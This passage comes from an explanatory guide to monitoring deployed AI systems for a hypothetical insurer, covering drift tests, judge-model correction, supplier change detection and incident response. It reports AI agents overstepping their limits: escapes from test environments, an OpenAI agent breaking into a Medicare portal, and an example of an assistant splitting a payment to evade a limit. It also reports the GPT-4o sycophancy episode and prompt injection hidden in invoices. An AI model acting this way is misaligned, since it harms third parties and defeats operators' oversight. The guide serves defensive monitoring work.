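More sophisticated tests compare whole images or documents without sorting them into bins, but an alarm still does not establish that the model has become less accurate. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. (The paper uses "data drift" loosely for all three kinds of change.) The model's AUC, averaged over the 14 conditions it checked for, stayed roughly level during the first wave of the pandemic, while a test that compared both the images and the model's outputs detected the change after a delay.

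The researchers then artificially altered the mix of patients. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. With 500 images, the test never detected an increase in the share of men, but with 4,000 it detected a 40% increase. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

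Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor inputs as well as accuracy. Their results support this where correct answers arrive late, because staff can use a drift alarm to decide when to measure accuracy again. The results don't show that the drift did any harm, but the steady average doesn't prove it was safe, because in some of the artificial tests the results for individual conditions changed much more than the average did.

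Newer experiments distinguish more clearly between detectable changes and harmful ones. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered the internal numbers of two public X-ray models, but only in directions that do not affect the last layer's output. The models' outputs stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. A drift test on the internal numbers still raised an alarm in all six trials, while a test on the outputs raised none.

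They also changed the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The internal test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. The average change in the output probabilities best predicted how much the models' squared error would grow, and the internal measures did no better than a guess from past averages. But an internal measure ranked best when harm was measured in other ways. Both models had performed below the researchers' minimum standard on the unaltered X-rays, so the rankings may not apply to a good model. The control with unchanged outputs doesn't depend on the models' quality, and it is strong evidence that a drift alarm can be completely harmless. The insurer should respond to such an alarm by checking more claims, and retrain only if the error rate has risen.

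### When correct answers arrive late or never

An investigation of suspected fraud can take months, and nobody investigates most claims. The insurer has three main ways to estimate the current error rate.

| Method | What it assumes | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate a small random sample | The sample represents all claims, and investigators are right | Random variation, or a sample with too few rare cases |
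| Estimate errors from the model's confidence | A given level of confidence means the same as before | Concept drift |
| Count a proxy, such as successful appeals | Errors lead to appeals at a steady rate | A change in how customers complain |

Using a labelled sample requires the fewest assumptions but a lot of work. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 11.5% to 14% in a single test, the insurer would have to investigate about 1,350 claims, even if it knew the baseline exactly. The sample must also include claims with low scores, because investigating only flagged claims would show how many honest customers the model flags but not how much fraud it misses.

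An operator can estimate a model's error rate from its confidence with almost no extra work. If the model's probabilities are accurate, a claim to which it gives a 10% chance of fraud has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, and the operator can add up the expected errors over all claims. Similarly, in the table of claim sizes, the insurer could have estimated the new error rate of 14% by applying the old error rates to the new shares, without investigating any claims. But after the invoice trick, the same calculation would still give 11.5% when the true rate was 16.5%. Some methods train a second model to predict the first one's errors, but these can also fail if the errors change while the second model's inputs stay the same.

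Proxy outcomes depend on people outside the workload, so they can change even when the model's accuracy does not. If one in five wrongly flagged customers appeals successfully, 40 successful appeals suggest 200 mistakes. But if the insurer redesigns its website and the appeal form becomes harder to find, only one in ten may appeal successfully. The same 200 mistakes then lead to 20 successful appeals, and the model seems to have improved. Appeals also reveal only customers who were wrongly flagged, since a fraudster who gets paid has no reason to appeal.

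These methods are most useful together. The insurer can calculate the confidence estimate daily and investigate a random sample each month. If both rise to 14%, the mix of claims has probably changed. If the sample gives 16.5% while the confidence estimate stays at 11.5%, concept drift is more likely.

### A fixed test set for the assistant

The document assistant has no single score to track, so the insurer needs a set of test cases with known requirements. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a compact set that covers the main tasks and past failures. Reasons to rerun the whole set include changes to the model, its instructions or the way search ranks documents, and major updates to the documents themselves. Two good summaries can use different words, so the tests check for broken requirements, such as a wrong fact or a missing refusal, rather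 than for identical text.

Some requirements concern the format of the answer. If the payment system expects an amount in a particular field and the assistant writes it in a sentence, the payment fails even though the summary is correct. Ordinary code can check the format on every run.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, suggests measuring change between two versions as the share of requests for which the type of outcome differs. If the insurer runs 1,000 invented claims through both versions and the new one approves, refuses or refers 50 of them differently, the measure is 5%. A change may be an improvement, so the measure is mainly useful for identifying which 50 claims staff need to read. It doesn't detect a summary that has become wrong while the decision stayed the same, so staff still have to score the content.

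Reading individual cases is necessary because the average can improve while some cases get worse. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compared an open model before and after extra training on repeated runs of simulated business tasks. On 100 car insurance tasks, the average success rate rose from 47.9% to 56.5%. The observed rate rose on 58 of the tasks but fell on 28. Many of these differences may be due to chance, since only 32 of the 100 tasks had a statistically significant change in either direction.

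Nobody has found a dependable way to predict which cases an update will break, so the insurer is safer running its whole test set, even though testing only those cases would take less work. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined several updates on six benchmarks. The new model's confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics, while comparing the old and new versions worked better for harder mathematics and code.

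### Repeated runs

A single pass through the test set says little about consistency. If an assistant succeeds on 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is:

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

So a third of the time, at least one of the eight attempts fails. Researchers call the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed pass^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds pass@k. Suppliers may prefer to quote pass@k because it rises with every extra attempt, but a customer whose payment goes wrong is not helped much if another attempt would have worked. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5 to operate a computer succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%.

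Milletarì and Kundu explain why operators should calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. The same overall success rate can conceal very different behaviour:

| How the average of 95% arises | Average chance that the same claim succeeds eight times out of eight |
|---|---|
| Every claim succeeds on 95% of attempts | 66% |
| Half the claims always succeed, and half succeed on 90% of attempts | 72% |
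| 95% of the claims always succeed, and 5% never do | 95% |

The assistant in the bottom row is the most consistent, and its faults are the easiest to find because they recur every time. However, a staff member who processes eight different claims chosen at random has a 66% chance of getting all eight right, whichever of the three assistants they use.

Estimating pass^k takes more runs than one might expect. Suppose the insurer runs one claim ten times and the assistant succeeds nine times. Raising 0.9 to the eighth power gives 43%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^8 on average. The unbiased estimate is the share of possible groups of eight runs that contain only successes. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs out of ten, and nine leave out the failure, so the estimate is 9 ÷ 45 = 20%. The large gap between the two estimates shows how uncertain both are after ten runs.

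Extra runs of the same tasks also cannot replace extra tasks. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs per task, Milletarì and Kundu calculated a standard error of 7.3 percentage points for the average success rate over all tasks of that kind. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have given a far too low standard error of 2.5 points.

The calculation assumes that one attempt doesn't affect the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this is true only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. If the first test run pays an invoice, the payment system will reject the same invoice on the second run, and the tester will record a failure that the assistant did not cause. The insurer should reset its test database before each run.

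Similar arithmetic applies to the steps within one task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, given that all the earlier ones did, a task of 8 steps succeeds 92% of the time and one of 32 steps only 72%. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models and found that success fell with length on every task that was not trivial for the model. Good results on short tasks were almost no guide to results on long ones. Multiplying the steps' unconditional success rates can mislead, because the steps may depend on each other. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the product underestimates the task's success rate if success at one step makes success at the next more likely. The safest course is to test whole tasks of the length the assistant handles in practice.

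### How consistent are current agents?

Accuracy has improved faster than consistency. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks that required web searches and work with files, and 26 tasks in airline customer service. They ran each task five times, with randomness set to zero where the supplier allowed it.

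The researchers calculated consistency for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Because an agent that fails every time gets a perfect score, the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

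Most of the agents worked well when tools failed or data arrived in a different format. Many did worse when the instructions were reworded, although the newest models handled this somewhat better. The insurer should therefore include several wordings of each request in its test set. In the customer service tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is also the insurer's main worry.

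The study covers only two kinds of task, with one way of running the agent for each, and the leading suppliers have released stronger models since. But it is good evidence that a more accurate model is not automatically more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a 90% success rate may be acceptable for an assistant whose work a person reviews and unacceptable for one that acts alone. The insurer's staff read the assistant's summaries, but small payments go out without review, so the payments need the stricter target.

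### Correcting a second model that acts as judge

If the insurer uses a second language model to mark each summary as good or bad, the judge's own mistakes distort the reported pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an old correction from medical testing. Staff first grade a sample of summaries themselves, to measure what share of good summaries the judge passes and what share of bad ones it fails. Then:

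true pass rate = (reported pass rate + share of bad failed − 1) ÷ (share of good passed + share of bad failed − 1)

Suppose that the judge passes 95% of good summaries, fails 70% of bad ones, and reports an overall pass rate of 70%:

(0.70 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.40 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 62%

We can check this with an example of 1,000 summaries, of which 615 are good and 385 are bad. The judge passes about 585 of the good ones and 115 of the bad ones, or 700 in all.

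With this judge, the reported rate is too high when the true rate is below about 86% and too low when it is above that. If 97% of the summaries were good, the reported rate would be 93%. The judge's scores also understate changes. A true fall of 10 percentage points appears as a fall of 6.5, so an alarm that uses uncorrected scores will detect a decline more slowly.

Correcting for the judge's mistakes also shows how uncertain the estimate is. If the judge marks 1,000 summaries and the insurer ignores its mistakes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 73%, which excludes the best estimate of 62%. If staff measured the judge on 100 good and 100 bad summaries, the method of Lee and colleagues gives an interval from about 53% to 70%. Having the judge mark more summaries would narrow this interval only slightly, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 that staff graded.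 In this example, having staff grade more bad summaries would help most.

The correction fails if the judge's error rates change. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied two models' answers to exam questions and measured a judge's quality by the formula's denominator, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 for the first model's answers and only 0.09 for the second's. If a tester measures the judge's error rates on one model's answers and applies them to another's, the comparison can favour the worse model with high confidence.

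The insurer could make this mistake after an update. Suppose the new assistant is no better but writes more fluently, and the judge now fails only 50% of its bad summaries. The reported pass rate rises from 70% to 78%. With the old correction, the insurer would conclude that the true rate had risen from 62% to 73%, even though it had not changed. Staff should therefore grade a new sample after every change to the assistant's model.

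Fiedler found another correction more stable when the judge is weak. It takes the staff's grades on a sample of the current assistant's work and adjusts them by the difference between the judge's average score on all summaries and its average on that sample. Lee and colleagues object that such methods can be biased if the graded sample has a different mix from the summaries under test. The insurer can avoid this by choosing the sample at random from the same week's summaries. If the denominator is close to zero, neither correction helps much, and staff should grade more of the work themselves.

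Each new version of the judge also needs to be measured again. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that grade search results. With one set of instructions, only 2.3% of grades got worse between two recent versions of Google's Gemini Flash, but many more got worse with other instructions and larger updates. Li's fixed set of graded examples, described earlier, can detect this kind of decline.

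### Unannounced supplier updates

The insurer can repeat its tests after an update only if it knows the model has been updated. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested how often suppliers change a model without notice. They monitored 189 model services from ten suppliers, for more than four months in all. Every hour they sent each service the single letter "x" and asked for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply. They also looked at the probabilities that some suppliers return for the most likely tokens, which shift when almost anything in the model changes.

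The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per service per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at one supplier to zero on OpenAI's 19 services. All but three of the changes affected models whose weights are public, which customers might expect to be the most stable. When the researchers asked four suppliers about earlier changes, two did not answer and two declined to give details, so most of the changes remain unconfirmed. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through one large marketplace returned the probabilities the test needs.

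A later test needs only the text of the reply. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts on which two first words are almost exactly tied:

1. Send the model many very short prompts, three times each, with randomness at its lowest setting. Most prompts get the same first word every time. Keep five that don't.
2. Send each of the five prompts 50 times and record how often each first word appears.
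3. Send each prompt three more times at every later check.
4. If one word now wins consistently, the tie has broken, and the model or the way the supplier runs it has probably changed.

The researchers checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A supplier's public log confirmed one of these changes, in which requests for one model had started going to an entirely different model. They chose inexpensive services, so lasting changes may be less common for leading models.

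Neither test shows whether a change matters to the insurer. For example, a supplier might have installed new processors that slightly alter the probabilities but leave every summary as good as before. The insurer can run one of these inexpensive tests hourly, and run its own test set whenever that test detects a change.

Some faults affect only part of the traffic. Chauvin and colleagues note that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. If each request had an independent 16% chance of reaching a faulty server, a nightly test with one request would miss the fault on 84% of nights. A test with twenty requests would have a 97% chance of reaching a faulty server at least once, though the degraded answer might still pass.

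A dishonest supplier could send some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) describes a method that measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. In 13 of 16 experiments, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting a supplier that swapped 10% of answers, using 200 requests costing less than $0.16. In one experiment, it almost never detected a swap to the previous version of the same model. The tester also needs the advertised model's weights, so the method would not work for the closed model that the insurer rents.

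### Version pinning

Many suppliers let customers request an exact version of a model, which is called version pinning. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting with version pinning to avoid silent changes. The lack of detected changes at OpenAI suggests that some suppliers keep their models stable.

An insurer that pins a model must still trust the supplier not to change it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that a supplier may replace a hosted model without changing the address customers send requests to. A supplier can also keep the model's weights but change the software or processors that run it. The insurer should therefore keep testing a pinned model, although it may test less often.

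When the supplier withdraws a pinned version, the insurer has to switch to a newer one, perhaps skipping several versions. It can reduce the risk by running the new version alongside the current one for a few weeks before switching. The new version processes the same claims but cannot approve payments, and staff review the cases where the two versions' outputs differ.

### Latency and availability

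Latency, the time between a request and the answer, matters because an accurate answer is of no use if it arrives too late. An average can hide long waits, so operators usually track percentiles, such as the time within which 99% of requests finish. Even percentiles can understate how often staff wait, because one task may need several model calls. If the assistant calls the model eight times to summarise one claim, and each call independently has a 1% chance of being slow, nearly 8% of summaries include at least one slow call.

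Agents make latency harder to predict. Rabanser and colleagues found that the computing power an agent used for the same task varied greatly between runs, especially on web search tasks. The insurer should limit the time and money the assistant can spend on each claim, and pass the claim to an employee when the assistant reaches either limit.

Availability also falls when a workload depends on several services. A service with 99.9% availability is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The assistant needs the supplier's model, the document search and the payment system, so if each has 99.9% availability and they fail at different times, the assistant is down for about 130 minutes. Automatic retries can hide short failures, but they make the payment system's check for repeated invoice numbers essential, because a retry could submit the same invoice twice.

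The most useful measure is the share of requests that receive a complete, usable answer within the time limit, because it combines these concerns. If the supplier answers 9,990 of the insurer's 10,000 requests, but 150 answers arrive too late and another 90 lack the payment amount, the supplier can truthfully report 99.9% availability even though staff get a usable answer on time for only 97.5% of requests.

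## Investigating an alarm and restoring service

An alarm shows that a measurement has crossed a threshold, but not why. Suppose that every night the insurer runs 100 invented claims that its document assistant should refuse to pay. The assistant usually approves one or two of them by mistake, and last night it approved nine. The team has to stop any losses and find the cause without destroying the evidence. A sensible order is:

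1. Confirm that the signal is real.
2. Preserve the evidence.
3. Limit what the workload can do.
4. Separate the possible causes.
5. Fix the cause.
6. Re-test security, privacy and validity.
7. Restore the service in stages.

### Confirming the signal and saving the evidence

Microsoft warns in its incident response guidance that a model may answer the same prompt differently tomorrow, so one clean repeat is weak evidence. The team needs 29 clean runs to rule out, with 95% confidence, that the assistant wrongly approves a particular claim in 10% or more of runs. Someone should also read the nine approved claims to check whether the test was wrong to count them as errors.

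The losses may continue while the team checks. It pays to limit the workload before confirming the alarm if:

chance that the alarm is real > hourly cost of the limit ÷ hourly loss from the fault

In the earlier example, a fault in the assistant costs $10,000 a day, or about $417 an hour. If manual approval of payments costs an extra $100 an hour in staff time, the insurer should suspend automatic payments whenever the alarm has more than a 24% chance of being real. For an attack that drains $5,000 an hour, that threshold falls to 2%.

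Containing a workload can erase evidence of what went wrong. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an initiative of companies, governments and academics, therefore recommends copying that evidence first. Its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists what to save, including the prompts, settings, model version, tool calls and state of the search index. Investigators also need the raw answers, because the model may never produce them again. The insurer cannot copy its rented model, so it should record the exact version name and ask the supplier to keep the supplier's logs. It also has to pause automatic deletion for the sessions under investigation, or their text will be deleted after 30 days.

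If there is no time to copy anything, the insurer can block payments in the payment system. This stops the losses and preserves the assistant's instructions, index and memory as evidence.

### Limiting the workload's powers

CoSAI matches containment to the system's design. For an assistant that remembers past conversations, the team can reset the memory and isolate each session. For one that searches documents, the team can quarantine the suspect ones, and for an agent it can disable tools. The insurer's assistant both searches and acts, so the team might suspend its payments and remove the past week's invoices from the index. Staff can keep using the summaries if they check them against the originals.

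Organisations often lose time deciding who may do this. An expert quoted in Security Magazine describes decisions being passed up from manager to manager to the chief executive, and argues that the response plan should name the person who can shut off access. That person also needs protection from blame if the shutdown proves unnecessary. The insurer could let any duty manager suspend payments at night, but only the head of claims restore them. Speed matters more as attackers automate their work. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports on new guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

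### Separating the causes

Each likely cause leaves a different pattern:

| Check | Attack | Data drift | Supplier change | Infrastructure fault | Broken monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of invented claims | Usually unchanged | Unchanged | Scores change on every run | Scores change on some runs | Scores change, but staff find the answers as good as before |
| Where the failures are | A few accounts, payees or documents | One type of claim or customer | Many types of claim | One server, region or time of day | Wherever the monitor measures |
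| How they began | Often after failed attempts | Usually gradually | Suddenly, often for other customers too | Suddenly, often after a deployment, and may come and go | After a change to the judge, test or log |
| What makes a failed case pass | Removing the attacker's text | Nothing, until someone updates the model or its instructions | Using the old version | Using another server | Having a person grade it |

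The insurer's alarm came from the fixed set, which makes data drift unlikely. The team should check the monitor first, because that takes minutes and a fault there would make the other evidence unreliable. Concept drift produces much the same pattern as data drift, except that the mix of inputs may look normal.

Two causes can also coincide. Suppose the supplier released a new model on Monday, the same day that an engineer edited the assistant's instructions, and the assistant has mishandled 60 real claims since. The team can run those claims again in a test copy that cannot make payments, changing one part at a time:

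| Run | Claims handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 6 of 60 |
| Last week's instructions | 8 of 60 |
| Last week's model | 54 of 60 |

The new model is almost certainly the main cause. The run with nothing changed is necessary because some failures are random and pass on a second attempt. Without it, the team might have concluded that the old instructions repaired eight claims.

### Remedies and what they leave unfixed

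| Remedy | Typical speed | Side effects | What it leaves unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back to an earlier version | Minutes to a day | Loses later improvements and may bring back old faults | Causes outside the part that the team rolled back |
| Filter inputs or outputs | Hours | Blocks some valid claims | The model's weakness, and attacks the filter does not recognise |
| Remove a tool | Minutes | Staff do the work by hand | Wrong summaries, and leaks through the remaining channels |
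| Retrain the model | Days to months | May make other cases worse | Poisoned records still in the training data |
| Switch off the workload | Minutes | Delays every claim | The cause, and payments already made |

A team often needs a fast remedy to stop the harm and a slower one to remove the cause. The insurer can roll back a rented model only until the withdrawal date listed in its inventory.

A repair that helps with one of the three criteria can harm another. Suppose that the insurer receives 2,000 documents a day and four of them contain hidden instructions. The team considers a stricter filter:

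| Filter | Attacks it blocks per day | Valid documents it blocks per day |
|---|---|---|
| Current (catches 50% of attacks, blocks 0.1% of valid documents) | 2 | 2 |
| Stricter (catches 75% of attacks, blocks 3% of valid documents) | 3 | 60 |

The stricter filter stops one more attack a day but holds up 58 more legitimate documents. Some senders may be affected much more than others. If one hospital's letters always ask the reader to pay the balance into a certain account, the filter could hold up letters for nearly all of its patients. For attacks that redirect payments, the fixed rule on payees protects the insurer without holding up these documents.

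Other repairs have similar problems. Keeping session text longer helps investigators but exposes more of it to theft, and retraining the fraud model uses more of the privacy budget. Rolling back the assistant may fix its bad summaries but bring back a vulnerability to prompt injection that the newer model had removed.

### Re-testing and restoring

The re-test should therefore include the stored attacks and the privacy tests as well as the cases that failed. The team should write 100 new invented claims, because engineers may have fitted the repair to the old ones. The team might accept the repair if the assistant wrongly approves three or fewer of them. An assistant that has returned to its usual error rate of about 1.5% would pass this test about 93% of the time, while one still at 9% would pass about 2% of the time.

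CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, with extra monitoring and approval from managers at the main stages. The insurer might first allow automatic payments up to $50 and have staff check each one, then return to the full $500 limit after a week without problems. CoSAI also suggests holding a review within one to two weeks of the repair, to look for weaknesses in the system rather than someone to blame.

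### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three bugs:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | Worse answers | Corrected routing, from 4 September |
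| A wrong setting on servers that use Google's AI chips | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| New code for choosing each word triggered a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips | 25 or 26 August | The likeliest word sometimes dropped out | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

At first the routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the complaints looked like ordinary variation. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how the service spreads requests across servers, which sent many more requests to the wrong machines, up to 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, its programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type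 of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so the fault affected some users much more than average.

Anthropic had tests and tried new versions on small groups of users before wider release. Its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and could still reach a correct answer. The results were also too noisy to distinguish a working system from a broken one. Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't indicate a single cause.

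Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Engineers had limited access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, so they often could not see the failures they needed to reproduce. But the rules also protected people from needless reading of their conversations. Anthropic promised tools for investigating users' reports without weakening that protection. The insurer could add a button that lets a claims handler send a faulty summary to an engineer with the claimant's name removed.

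The compiler fault had a longer history. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most probable word when randomness was set to zero. Parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they sometimes ranked different words first. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. That fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation and accepted a small loss of efficiency. It also rolled back the code for Sonnet 4, although it could not reproduce the fault there.

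Anthropic announced on 12 September in its public log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes, and it closed the incident on 17 September. The routing fault had lasted 30 days before the first repair. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the live service. A nightly test on a separate test server would have missed the routing fault, however good its questions were.

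### OpenAI's withdrawn update

OpenAI found its fault much faster because there was one obvious possible cause, an update to GPT-4o released on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

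Staff watched the early results for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they knew something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems.

The update had generally scored well on prepared questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because the scores and user response were good. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

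OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained the model, which was probably one cause of the fault, since people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. This also helps to explain why the trial with users did not expose the fault, because the company judged the trial by such ratings too, and ratings that reward flattery will not reveal it. The insurer would make the same mistake if it judged the assistant by claimants' satisfaction with its decisions, because people rarely complain when they receive money they were not owed.

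The rollback restored the earlier behaviour but did not change the training process or add the missing test. OpenAI therefore committed to adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and to letting concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

### Control incidents, near-misses and cybersecurity incidents

Neither company had to deal with an intruder or a disobedient agent. In October 2026, three US agencies published advice for cases in which an agent oversteps its instructions. It followed a summer in which several AI companies disclosed that models had escaped from test environments and broken into outside systems, according to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations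 that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies note that it may also suit those that deploy them. (The NSA is the National Security Agency.)

The agencies distinguish three kinds of event:

| Event | Meaning | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Control incident | An agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and these compromise the limits or oversight its operator set | The assistant finds a way to split a $900 payment in two to get under the limit |
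| Control near-miss | No control incident occurs, but there was an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one | The assistant tries to split the payment, and the payment system refuses |
| Cybersecurity incident | An event endangers information or a computer system without lawful authority, or breaks security rules or the law | A thief uses a stolen password to read claim files |

In a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem, while in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without being asked to. But the agencies treat an action that follows from a prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker directed it. If the insurer's assistant pays a stranger, the payment is a cybersecurity incident if hidden text in an invoice caused it and a control incident if the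 assistant acted unprompted. The team may not know which it has until it identifies the cause, so the first report should leave the category open.

The ten practices follow the life of an incident:

| Stage | Key practices | What the insurer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Build readiness among staff. | Give the assistant only the access it needs, and rehearse a shutdown |
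| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors. | Compare each tool call with the task, and plant test cases |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity. | Copy the session, then withdraw the payment tool |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming. | Repeat the forbidden action in a test and confirm that it fails |
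| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. | Call the claimants and the supplier, then the regulator |

The advice on preparation is the most useful for an ordinary company. The agencies want operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit wrong settings, to send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, and to build a way to stop an agent quickly. They also recommend agreeing on severity scores in advance and giving outsiders a way to report incidents. Johnson adds that they caution against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems, and want executives to know the risks before they decide to pause or restart a project.

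Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The objection has some force, because the organisation that trains an agent can rehearse its response, while the owner of a system the agent breaks into may never have dealt with that organisation.

### Gaps in AI incident management

Many companies have a tested plan for a stolen password or a ransomware attack, but Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, observes that not many have updated it for AI incidents. NIST also found gaps in preparedness and response in its November 2026 report on the workshop described earlier (Internal Report 8621). NIST still plans work that includes updating its main incident response guide (SP 800-61), producing resources for model developers, and improving how organisations collect evidence and share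 information.

NIST's workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, propose one set of guidance for attacks on AI and another for misuse and malfunction, with a focus on harm to national security and public safety. A fraud score that wrongly flags honest customers involves no attack, and it may be too minor for guidance with that focus. Companies will probably have to rely on their own procedures for such faults for some time.

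### The Medicare breach and the question of notification

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards, and its task was to research medical spending. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. For OpenAI this fits the definition of a control incident, and for the Australian government it was a cybersecurity incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

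| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after a review covering billions of agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

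The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Using a better address would have saved about a day and a half. Most of the delay came earlier, when OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to report it. The Australian Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

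OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information. The delay still mattered because anyone who found the flaw could exploit it, and the agency could not fix it until it knew about it. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

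An organisation may want to finish its investigation before it notifies anyone, since early reports are often wrong. That risk justifies delaying a public announcement more than it justifies delaying a private warning to the victim, who may hold the logs that would show what happened. A first notice can be short, but it needs to identify the system and the time, describe what the agent did, state what the sender does not yet know, and give a telephone number. The sender should then check that somebody has read it.

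The law may also set a deadline. The European Union's data protection law generally allows 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the regulator, but such a rule may not cover an incident like the Medicare one if the agent took no personal data. According to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026), new US reporting rules for critical infrastructure were close but still uncertain in September. The insurer therefore needs legal advice before an incident, and a contract requiring its supplier to phone a named person within a day of discovering one.

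## Judging a monitoring programme from outside

A supplier that has promised to phone the insurer about an incident can only do so if its own monitoring detects it. The insurer cannot run that monitoring itself. Likewise, the insurer's regulator and customers cannot run the insurer's monitoring, and must judge its programme from whatever it shows them.

### What to ask for

A written procedure is weak evidence, because an organisation can write one and never follow it. An assessor learns more by watching the monitoring at work. At the insurer, the assessor could pick a past date at random and ask for everything the monitors recorded that day, then plant a false invoice and measure how long the alarm takes.

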